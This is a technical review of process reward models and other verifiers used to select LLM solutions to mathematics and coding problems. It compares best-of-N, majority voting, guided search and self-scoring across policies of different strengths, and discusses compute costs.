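If a verifier helps little on very easy and very hard problems, the gain from using it on a fixed test should rise and then fall as the base model improves.

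Zhou and colleagues found such a peak when they used one verifier, GPT-4o, to filter solutions from policies of different strengths. Filtering raised the share of correct solutions most for weak to medium policies. On a set of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after. The peak appeared at most difficulty levels, and also on knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains for the strongest policies to GPT-4o missing more of their errors, but those policies also had fewer errors to filter, so both probably contributed.

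These general-purpose verifiers also rejected more correct solutions on hard problems. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the given one. For 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions in the hard group, the verifier had made a mistake in its own working. A PRM that only scores steps does not write out an answer, so it may not fail in the same way.

### The relative size of the verifier

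As Liu and colleagues moved to larger policies, the verifier's size advantage also shrank. Their largest PRM has 72 billion parameters, 144 times as many as their smallest policy and the same number as their largest. This matters because better problem-solvers tend to be better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues found a close, nearly linear relation between the two abilities across 15 models.

The PRM's size accounts for part of the 7B policy's gain. The policy reached 91.0% with a 72B PRM but only 88.0% with a 7B one, which reduces its gain over majority voting from 7.4 points to 4.4 and the share of errors removed from 45% to 27%. The 72B policy, whose PRM was no larger than itself, gained 4.6 points, with 36% of its errors removed. So when no policy has a PRM larger than itself, the gain does not shrink between 7B and 72B. Each of these two gains amounts to about 22 problems, so they don't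 establish that the gain is constant, but policy strength alone cannot explain the fall in the main table.

Some evidence also suggests that a verifier can help a stronger policy. Liu and colleagues report strong results from a 7B PRM with the 72B policy, and call for more work on such "weak-to-strong" supervision. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar result with a value model, which estimates from a partial solution how likely the policy is to finish correctly. The 1.5B value model was trained on solutions from a 1.5B DeepSeek policy. When it guided 7B and 14B DeepSeek policies, accuracy rose with more computation and did not level off. This would be useful if it holds more widely, because collecting training data from small policies takes much less computation.

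A PRM's training data can matter as much as model size. With 7B and 8B policies, Liu and colleagues found that search guided by the Math-Shepherd PRM or either of two RLHFlow PRMs often did worse than a majority vote. The Skywork and Qwen PRMs did well, and accuracy rose logarithmically with the PRMs' measured ability to judge steps. The gains in the main table therefore come from the best verifiers available in early 2025, and an average verifier would have produced smaller gains at every size.

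One problem from Liu and colleagues' paper shows how a PRM can misdirect a search. It asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the policy. With one RLHFlow PRM, beam search produced a short solution that reached 220, multiplied it by 3 and answered 660, which contains a 6. The PRM gave that multiplication step 0.87, the highest score in the solution. With the other RLHFlow PRM, the search tried 200, 220, 2200 and several other numbers before reaching the right answer, 2220. That solution used 2,419 tokens, against 890 for the wrong one. The second PRM was trained on longer solutions, averaging 333 tokens against 237, and Liu and colleagues suspect that PRMs favor solutions similar in length to those in their training data.

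Snell and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when they used a PRM trained on PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions to score PaLM 2's solutions. The PRM was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions, using labels derived from continuations, and it consistently beat an ORM by a margin that grew with the number of samples.

But when they fine-tuned the policy to revise its earlier answers, the PRM became less effective, and an ORM trained on the revising policy's own solutions did better than the older PRM. This shows that a verifier's fit to the policy can matter more than whether it was trained on step labels or whole-solution labels. It does not show that ORMs suit such policies better, because they trained no new PRM, as step labels would have cost too much. If developers update policies more often than PRMs, the measured benefit of PRMs will fall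 for that reason alone.

Snell and colleagues also found that their PRM beat the ORM even though they scored each solution by the PRM's last step only, which is close to how an ORM works. They suggest that step labels may have helped mainly during training, by teaching the verifier better internal representations. If so, a PRM could keep an advantage over an ORM even when its scores for the intermediate steps aren't used.

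### AIME24 and distilled reasoning models

MATH-500 leaves strong policies little room to improve, so Liu and colleagues also used AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With a PRM, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 3 problems and the 1.5B model solved 6, so their gains over a single attempt were at most 3 and 6 problems. The 7B model went from 4 problems to 11 with a 72B PRM, a gain of 7. On MATH-500, by contrast, the gain over one solution fell from 44.8 points to 14.2 across the same range of policies. The AIME24 counts are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that the gain peaks at stronger policies when the test is harder.

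The paper's title compares a 1B model with a 405B model, but which one does better depends on the test. With a PRM and 512 solutions per problem, Llama-3.2-1B solved 72.2% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-405B solved 71.4% with one solution per problem. On AIME24, the small model solved 3 problems and the large one solved 7. Search made up for the small model's weaknesses on problems within its reach, much as Snell and colleagues had found, but not on harder ones.

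Liu and colleagues also tested two distilled reasoning models, small models that learned by imitating the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The 7B version is stronger than Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500, with 92.4% in a single attempt against 83.8%. A PRM raised it to 95.2%, which removes 14 of its 38 errors. On AIME24, it went from 19 problems to 25, removing 6 of its 11 errors. It gained nearly as many problems on AIME24 as the ordinary 7B policy, although it started with 19 solved rather than 4. (The 1.5B distilled model reached 91.6% on MATH-500 and 19 of the 30 AIME24 problems with a PRM.)

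This is the paper's most favorable evidence that PRMs help strong policies, but the baseline is a single solution. Liu and colleagues do not report a majority vote for the distilled models, and a policy that solves 19 problems in one attempt would probably solve a few more by voting. The AIME24 gain is only six problems, and another set of random samples could easily change it by one or two. Their claim that the 7B distilled model beats DeepSeek-R1 on this test (83.3% to 79.8%) is also uncertain, because the difference is about one problem.

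The AIME24 results also suggested a weakness in the verifiers. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the chance that at least one sampled solution was correct rose a lot with the budget, but the accuracy of the PRM methods rose only moderately. The policies were producing correct solutions that the PRMs failed to pick. Liu and colleagues list four kinds of mistake behind such failures: low scores for correct steps, high scores for wrong ones, low scores in the wrong place, and scores that depend on the length of a step. All four occurred on both MATH and AIME24.

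### The same verifiers across newer policies

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler experiment, with the same verifiers and the same method for every policy. The paper mainly proposes a new PRM, but its tests include the Qwen team's existing 7B PRM and an outcome-trained verifier called OVM. OVM is trained at every step to predict whether the whole solution turns out right, so it differs from an ORM only in the number of places where it can give a score. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with best-of-N, averaged over N from 8 to 128, with policies in order of strength.

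| Policy | One solution | ORM | PRM | Gain of PRM over one solution | Share of errors removed by PRM | Process-outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 43.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 17.0 | 30% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 14.1 | 41% | 2.0 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 69.0% | 75.5% | 77.1% | 8.1 | 26% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 6.1 | 27% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 3.2 | 15% | −0.8 |

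The gain in points falls steadily as the policy's accuracy rises, whichever company made the policy. Accuracy predicts the gain better than size does here, since the 70B LLaMA3 model is weaker than the 1.7B Qwen3 model. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of errors removed also falls, from 41% to 15%, a steeper drop than any in the Qwen2.5 results. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gan and colleagues did not choose the best PRM and method for each policy.

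The PRM also picked slightly worse answers for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B, even though the larger model solves more problems in one attempt. This suggests that the PRM has trouble judging the stronger model's solutions, which is consistent with its training on solutions from older Qwen models. But OVM's gain also shrinks, from 12.1 points with Qwen3-1.7B to 4.0 with Qwen3-8B, so most of the decline is common to both kinds of verifier.

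The process-outcome gap goes from slightly positive for Qwen3-1.7B to slightly negative for Qwen3-8B, a swing of 2.8 points, or about 14 problems. This is weak evidence that step labels themselves lose value as policies improve. The two verifiers differ in size and training data, so the gap for either policy alone means little, but the change in the gap is more informative because both verifiers stayed the same while the policy changed.

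The experiment has no majority-voting baseline, so majority voting alone might have produced some of each gain. A sixth policy, an 8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, solved only 51.6% of the problems in one attempt. The older 7B distilled model in the study by Liu and colleagues solved 92.4% of the same 500 problems, so something in the setup, perhaps a length limit, probably cut the 8B model's solutions short. The 8B model's gains (9.4 points with the PRM and 10.8 with the ORM) are therefore hard to interpret.

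### Images and computer code

Outside text-only mathematics, the evidence is thinner, and one result goes in the opposite direction. In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) tested models on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. Best-of-N with a verifier scored 4 to 7 points below majority voting for three open models, but 1.4 points above it for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.3 points above it for GPT-4o mini, both commercial models.

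This is poor evidence that verifiers suit strong policies, because GPT-4o mini scored lower than one of the open models when each answered once. The scores are all multiples of 1/211, so the test probably had 211 questions and Gemini's gain was probably three questions. The verifier was also a general model that rated whole answers, and Ahmadpour and colleagues did not test a PRM with best-of-N.

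The results on computer code fit the disputed claim better. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72B PRM on mathematics and used it to choose among programs written by a 7B code model, a 32B code model, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Each table cell gives accuracy with majority voting, then with the PRM.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview |
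|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 81.5% → 86.0% | 85.8% → 91.5% | 86.8% → 89.6% |
| MBPP+ | 73.7% → 77.3% | 77.6% → 78.8% | 76.0% → 76.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.6% → 22.6% | 28.2% → 30.3% | 40.1% → 41.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 50.7% → 54.2% | 59.4% → 60.1% | 54.6% → 54.2% |

The average gain falls from 4.7 points for the 7B coder to 2.4 for the 32B coder and 1.1 for QwQ. On HumanEval+, however, the 32B coder gained more than the 7B coder. A second PRM, which Chen and colleagues trained on code, gave smaller average gains with the same downward trend.

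LiveCodeBench is the most informative of the four tests because even QwQ failed about 60% of its tasks. The gain still fell from 7.0 points to 2.1 and then 1.8, so the decline cannot be due to a lack of errors to correct. Either the policies' samples rarely included a working program, or the PRM could not tell which programs worked.

The verifier had only 4 programs per task to choose from for QwQ, compared with 8 for the coders. The voting baseline is also weak for code, because Chen and colleagues choose the most frequent final answer and two working programs seldom match word for word. For the 7B coder, voting scored only 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than a single program. The PRM's gains over voting may therefore look larger than they would against a vote that compared what the programs do.

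## Gains as more solutions are sampled

In Lightman and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the PRM's lead over the ORM widened as N grew. On the easiest problems, though, the ORM's accuracy fell with more samples, and Snell and colleagues saw the same with beam search. A larger N can raise or lower accuracy because it gives the verifier more right solutions to choose from but also more wrong ones, any of which may score high by mistake.

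### How a wrong solution wins

Suppose a verifier's score is a solution's true quality plus random noise. One candidate is right, and its true quality is two standard deviations of the noise above that of each wrong candidate (an invented figure). At least one wrong candidate outscores it about 8% of the time with 1 wrong candidate, 18% with 3, 40% with 15, and 62% with 63. The verifier judges each solution as accurately as before, but the highest of 63 noisy scores usually includes a large positive error, which is called the extreme-value effect.

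Sampling more solutions usually produces more right ones too, and luck raises some of their scores. With 4 right candidates and 60 wrong ones, the same proportion as 1 to 15, the verifier in this example picks a wrong one about 20% of the time instead of 40%. So the effect does not always make a larger N harmful.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Majority of the Bests* that if the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that best-of-N picks a right solution approaches cp / (1 − p + cp) as N grows. Here c is a right solution's chance of scoring at the very top of the verifier's range, divided by a wrong solution's chance. If c is 10, best-of-N accuracy approaches 34% on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, 81% on one it solves 30% of the time, and 99% on one it solves 90% of the time. If c is below 1, extra samples reduce accuracy. For example, if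 c is one third, accuracy on a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time falls to 75%. This may be what happened to the ORM on the easiest problems in 2023.

With unlimited samples, majority voting always gets the problem that the policy solves 90% of the time right, one percentage point better than best-of-N with c = 10. On the problem the policy solves 5% of the time, majority voting usually fails, while best-of-N succeeds a third of the time. A stronger policy reliably solves more of a test's problems, so as the policy improves, majority voting can overtake best-of-N at large N even if the verifier stays the same.

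### Risks that add up over many steps

Guided search uses the verifier to make repeated choices within each solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes the extreme-value effect in this setting. The paper calls a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. In the simplest case, the policy writes several candidate steps and the search keeps only the one with the highest PRM score.

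1. Each PRM score is the true value of the partial solution, plus a bias of limited size, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The noise is independent for each candidate.
2. Γ is the largest lead, before noise, that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one. Suppose the noise on every viable candidate stays below some cutoff λ, and the noise on at least one non-viable candidate exceeds Γ + λ. Then a non-viable candidate has the top score, and the search keeps it.
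3. With V viable and W non-viable candidates, the probability of this event is Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^W], where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The risk of a wrong choice is at least this large whatever the cutoff, so the most informative cutoff is the one that makes the expression largest.
4. If the risk at step t is at least δ_t, the chance that the search is still viable after T steps is at most (1 − δ_1)(1 − δ_2)…(1 − δ_T).

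For the earlier example with 1 right and 15 wrong candidates, the third step gives a lower bound of 20% on the risk, about half the true value. This loose bound still shows that a large W is dangerous even when each wrong candidate is clearly worse.

The fourth step explains why the search fails more often in long solutions, where it has more chances to make a mistake that it cannot undo. With a 5% risk per step, the chance of staying viable is 60% after 10 steps and 21% after 30. Joo and Klabjan's theorem assumes that the noise in individual scores shrinks or stays the same as a solution nears its end, although their abstract can be read as claiming that the scores get less reliable with depth.

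A weak policy makes all of this worse because fewer of its steps are viable. If this explanation is right, a stronger policy should make guided search safer, as long as the PRM can still tell the policy's good steps from its bad ones.

Keeping several candidates at each step also reduces the risk, since a beam of width w fails only if w non-viable candidates outscore every viable one. But a beam often contains near copies of the same partial solution, and a PRM that overrates one will probably overrate the others. Joo and Klabjan address this with maximin search, which keeps the set of candidates with the highest value of (sum of PRM scores) − B × √(sum of similarities). Similarity lies between 0 and 1, and the second sum covers all ordered pairs in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. The penalty is therefore 2B for four completely different candidates and 4B for four identical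 ones. B reflects how wrong the scores might be, which the method estimates from how much they vary within a solution.

They tested it with two small policies and a 1.5B PRM from Skywork. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where N is the number of solutions kept in parallel.

| Policy | N | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
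| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary guided search lost to best-of-N in three of the four settings. Maximin search recovered between 0.6 and 4.4 points with the same PRM, so part of the loss came from how ordinary search used the scores. In a test on only 100 problems, Joo and Klabjan added heavy artificial noise to the scores (standard deviation 1.0). Ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4%.

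The paper's headline improvement of 17–35% appears to be an average of relative gains, and the two AIME competitions inflate it. For the Qwen policy with N = 16, accuracy on AIME24 rises from 8.9% to 16.7%, which is a relative gain of 88% but only about two more questions out of 30. The study has no majority-voting baseline, so it can't show whether maximin search beats a plain vote.

### One policy on 23 test sets

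*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) did include a vote. It paired Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the Qwen team's 7B PRM and averaged accuracy over 23 sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows how much text the policy wrote, relative to eight ordinary solutions per problem.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Text written |
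|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 (ceiling for selection) | 79.8% | 1.0 |
| Best-of-8, scored by last step | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Step-by-step search, best of 6 candidates | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Majority voting | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Step-by-step search, best of 20 candidates | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

Pass@8 was 8.4 points above majority voting, and best-of-8 with the PRM closed 1.3 points of that gap, or about 15%. This probably understates the PRM slightly, because several of the test sets are multiple choice, where eight attempts often include the right letter by luck. On AQuA, which is multiple choice, pass@8 was 94.1%, while voting scored 78.0% and best-of-8 scored 76.0%. On MATH and OlympiadBench, where guessing is harder, the PRM closed slightly more than a fifth of the gap. That is still a small share,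 and the policy was much weaker than current models.

The two step-by-step searches test the extreme-value effect fairly directly, because they differ only in how many candidate steps the PRM chooses from. Going from 6 to 20 candidates tripled the amount of text generated and slightly lowered accuracy. Best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, reached a finished solution only 53% of the time.

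Monte Carlo tree search explores partial solutions by having the policy complete them and then scoring the finished attempts. Its low average comes from one test set, the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, where it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. That gap looks more like a fault in the run than a weakness of search. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, so tree search gains only 0.4 points while generating eleven times as much text.

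Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search did relatively well because it used only the scores of finished solutions. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, where the PRM's training problems came from, than on the other datasets. Even a PRM that judged every step perfectly would predict the final answer less well early in a solution, because the policy can still make a mistake after several correct steps.

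### Voting with scores

Majority voting ignores how good each solution looks, and best-of-N ignores how many solutions agree. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derived the best way to use both, assuming that solutions are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely. Each solution votes for its answer with the weight

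log [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)],

and the answer with the largest total wins. The first term compares how often right and wrong solutions get the PRM score s. In the second, q is the policy's success rate on the problem and m is the number of different answers.

With q at 0.3 and five answers, the second term is 0.54. A score four times as common among right solutions raises the weight to 1.93, and a score four times as common among wrong ones lowers it to −0.85. A badly scored solution then counts against its answer, which cannot happen in majority voting or best-of-N. With q at 0.9, the second term is 3.58 and the same two scores give weights of 4.97 and 2.20, so both solutions count in favor of their answers, and three badly scored solutions outvote one well-scored one. If the PRM's ability to separate right from wrong stays the same, the ideal method therefore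 moves toward a plain vote as the policy gets stronger.

Nobody knows q or the score distributions for a new problem, so Kuang and colleagues approximate the weight as logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) is log [s / (1 − s)]. Scores below the threshold b get negative weights. The researchers choose b on a small set of problems with known answers, separately for each of 35 pairs of policy and PRM. The best threshold differed between policies, so a threshold that works for one may make poor use of the PRM's information on another. The best weights also varied a lot between problems, so a single threshold for the whole dataset is still a compromise.

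*Majority of the Bests* combines scoring and voting in a similar way, but with a different procedure. It draws many random subsets of size m, with replacement, from the N scored solutions and picks the highest-scoring solution in each. The final answer is the most common answer among these winners. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the subsets don't actually need to be drawn. If the solutions are ranked from lowest to highest score, the one in position k wins a subset with probability (k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m, so the method is a vote weighted by rank.

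With 16 solutions and m = 4, the top solution gets 23% of the vote, the second 19% and the third 15%, while the bottom eight share 6%. If the top solution is wrong and the next two agree on the right answer, they outvote it, so a single lucky score can't decide the result on its own. Setting m to 1 gives plain majority voting, and a very large m gives best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to the square root of N or chose it automatically, and the two versions performed about equally well.

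### Gains for the strongest policies tested

The table shows results for calibrated voting with the Qwen team's 7B PRM, the strongest of the 7B and 8B PRMs on average. The results at N = 32 use problems from MATH's training set, and those at N = 112 use 300 problems from MATH-500.

| Policy | N | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Calibrated voting | Gain of calibrated over majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
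| Mistral-7B | 32 | 51.3% | 53.7% | 54.3% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 60.6% | 62.6% | 63.5% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 67.8% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 112 | 29.3% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 112 | 61.3% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 66.0% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 2.0 |

At N = 32, the gain hardly changes with the policy, and Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest policy, has the largest share of its errors removed (8%, against 6% for Mistral-7B). These gains may be inflated because this PRM was trained on MATH problems. On MATH-500, the gain falls from 8.3 points for the weakest policy to 2.0 points, or six problems, for the strongest. With three of the other PRMs, the strongest policy gained one problem.

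At N = 32, plain best-of-N beat majority voting for Qwen2.5-7B with four of the five PRMs that Kuang and colleagues report in detail. At N = 112, it did worse than majority voting with four of the five, by 2.7 to 6.3 points. The two tests used different problems, so N may not be the only cause, but the extreme-value effect predicts a change in this direction. Calibrated voting never did worse than majority voting for this model at N = 112.

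(Two DeepSeek policies, apparently distilled reasoning models, gained 8 to 11 points with the Qwen PRM. But they scored only 52% to 57% by voting, so a length limit may have cut their solutions short, as it probably did for the distilled model that Gan and colleagues tested.)

Rakhsha and colleagues also found that the gain persisted for their stronger policies. With 128 sampled solutions, their method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% with voting to 68.5% or 70.0%, depending on the verifier. With either verifier, best-of-N did worse than voting. On GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B already scored 88.2% by voting, the method reached 91.8% with one verifier and 90.5% with the other, cutting errors by about 30% and 20%. But these verifiers score whole solutions, so the experiments support adding a verifier to a vote and don't show whether step labels help. The policies in both studies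 have at most 9 billion parameters, so the question remains open for much stronger models.

### Scoring against drawing more samples

All these comparisons use the same N for voting and the verifier, so they leave out the compute used for scoring. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes it for generative verifiers. If a policy writes S solutions and a verifier of the same size writes V checks of each, the total compute is proportional to S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In the paper's main setup, λ was 2 and V was 32, so a checked solution took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one.

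Counting only solutions, the verifier looked efficient, since it matched majority voting with a quarter as many. Counting all compute, the verifier with Llama-3.1-8B needed eight times as much as voting to match it on 128 MATH problems, and 128 times as much to improve on the best voting result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so the verifier became worthwhile only when more samples barely helped. It helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. Singhi and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 70B model and with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They also found that as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

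A PRM uses much less compute than a generative verifier, because it reads each solution once and writes nothing. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) concludes that verifiers which output a score directly are more practical than generative ones under realistic budgets. But if reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, scoring a solution with a PRM the size of the policy takes as much as drawing another sample, so best-of-8 should be compared with a vote among 16 solutions. Cinquin and colleagues compared it with a vote among 8. Kuang and colleagues report that calibrated voting needs only about a fifth of the compute of an uncalibrated vote on MATH-500, but both votes use the same PRM scores.

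By the same accounting, a PRM adds relatively less compute as the policy grows. Scoring one solution from a 1.5B policy with a 72B PRM takes about as much compute as sampling 48 more solutions, so the largest gains that Liu and colleagues reported also required the most compute relative to sampling. A 7B PRM adds only about a tenth to the compute of a 72B policy, so even a gain of one or two points may be worthwhile, especially once extra votes no longer change the answer.

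## Reranking the solutions of reasoning models

Most of the policies in the sampling experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on two much stronger policies. Their result is the most direct evidence that the advantage of PRMs shrinks as policies improve.

The solutions came from QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models from early 2025. Each model generated up to 64 solutions to every problem from three competitions: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 30 problems each, and CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school olympiad with 18. The Qwen team's 72B PRM then ranked the solutions by their lowest step score. The table shows how many problems each method solved with 64 solutions. In the self-scoring column, the model that generated the solutions also scored them.

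| Policy | Test | One solution | Majority voting | PRM | Self-scoring | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | CNMO 2024 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 19 | 23 | 23 | 25 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CNMO 2024 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

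The PRM and majority voting tied in all six rows, but not because the samples lacked right solutions. On AIME 2025, QwQ's samples included a right solution to 93.3% of the problems, while the PRM and majority voting each solved 76.7%. Over the three tests, a perfect selector would have solved nine more problems than majority voting with QwQ's samples and eight more with R1's.

The PRM raises QwQ's total from 56 problems with a single solution to 64, and R1's from 57 to 64, but majority voting achieves all of that gain without a verifier. The AIME gains that Liu and colleagues reported for distilled reasoning models were also measured against a single solution, so they don't conflict with this result.

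### How much a tie on 78 problems can show

Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 5.6 on CNMO. If the PRM's true gain were 4.6 points, as Liu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH-500, it would solve three or four more of the 78 problems than the vote. If, hypothetically, the two methods got different results on six problems, chance alone would typically shift the net difference by two or three problems, so the methods could tie even if the PRM had a gain of that size. The experiment rules out gains as large as the 10 to 30 points that PRMs gave small policies. The two models also faced the same problems, so their results are not independent.

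Feng and colleagues also tested 8, 16 and 32 solutions per problem, which makes 24 comparisons in all. The PRM tied with the majority vote in 17, did worse in five and better in two, usually by a single problem. Two of the figures for eight solutions must be wrong or come from different samples. QwQ's PRM score on CNMO, 76.7%, is not a possible share of 18 problems, and its pass@8 on AIME 2025 is lower than its majority-vote score. The pass@64 figures look sound because they agree with a separate count of correct solutions to the hardest problems.

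That count also shows how hard the PRM's task was. On four of the AIME 2025 problems, QwQ wrote between one and four right solutions out of 64, so the PRM had to score one of them above at least 60 wrong ones, which is where the extreme-value effect is worst. R1 wrote more right solutions to its hard problems, with 6, 14 and 22 on three of the AIME 2025 problems, which should have given a good verifier a reasonable chance.

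The PRM may also have been a poor fit for these policies. It scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one bad step can give a long solution a low score even if the policy later corrects the mistake. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) also found the same PRM weak on long reasoning, because its scores for R1's and a Google model's reasoning overlapped heavily.

In the Qwen team's tests, this PRM beat majority voting by 3.1 points with a 7B policy and by 0.5 points with a 72B policy. The zero gain for reasoning models continues that decline, although the test sets differ. Feng and colleagues did not test a weaker policy, so their conclusion that PRMs help weaker models depends on other studies. They also did not test an ORM, so the tie doesn't show whether step labels in particular have lost their value.

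### Models that judge their own solutions

In Feng and colleagues' self-scoring method, Self-PRM, the policy judges each of its own solutions, and its judgements determine which one to return. They had reason to expect this to work. On ProcessBench, QwQ and R1 were better than the 72B PRM at finding mistakes in other models' solutions, with average F1 scores of 83.7 and 83.5 against 78.3, although neither was trained on step labels. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning without step labels, its ProcessBench score rose along with its accuracy, and often sooner.

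With 64 solutions, self-scoring solved 66 of the 78 problems for each model, two more than voting. It did no worse than voting in any of the 24 comparisons. The gain was between one and three problems at every number of solutions tested, and for QwQ it was no larger at 64 solutions than at 16. Like generative verifiers, self-scoring uses far more compute than voting. Extra votes would not have been a better use of that compute, since neither model's voting score changed between 32 and 64 solutions.

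The models judged their own solutions poorly on the hardest problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, but only 2 of those were right (3.6%). R1 accepted 39 of its 64, and 10 of those were right (26%). Feng and colleagues took R1's higher figure as a sign that stronger models judge themselves more reliably. But R1 also solved the problem more often, with 19 of its 64 solutions right (30%) compared with 3 of QwQ's 64 (4.7%). For both models, a solution picked at random from all 64 was slightly more likely to be right than one the model had accepted.

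The other hard problems listed show a similar pattern. Among those with at least one correct solution, QwQ accepted 6 of 18 correct solutions (33%) and 118 of 430 incorrect ones (27%). R1 accepted 37 of 107 correct solutions (35%) and 110 of 405 incorrect ones (27%). R1 was hardly better than QwQ at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it had more correct solutions to accept. These were the hardest problems, so self-scoring probably works better on the rest of the test.

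One reason may be that the model judges each solution in isolation. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has no fixed scale for such scores and often rates a plausible wrong solution too highly. Its method instead shows the model two of its solutions side by side and has it rate each from 1 to 10. A comparison counts for more when the two ratings are further apart. After the first rounds, the method mostly pairs solutions with similar records, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, because close contests are the most informative.

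Singh and colleagues tested pairwise comparison with 16 solutions per problem from two open GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and two small Qwen3 models. It improved accuracy by up to 10% over scoring solutions one at a time, and it helped most on hard problems. This result doesn't show whether pairwise comparison would beat a majority vote on mathematics.

### Whole-solution scores combined with a vote

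Feng and colleagues used the PRM only for best-of-N. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* shows why that matters. Its verifier gives one score to each whole solution, so it is an ORM. The researchers trained this 1.5B model on solutions to the same problems from ten reasoning models, teaching it to rank every correct solution above every wrong one. The verifier reads only the final write-up that follows the reasoning. A version that also read the reasoning did worse with every selection method.

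The policy in the main test was a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which generated 32 solutions per problem. LiveBench Math is a collection of recent mathematics questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
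| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

By itself, the verifier did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests, by as much as 5.8 points. Combining its scores with the vote beat voting alone on every test, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

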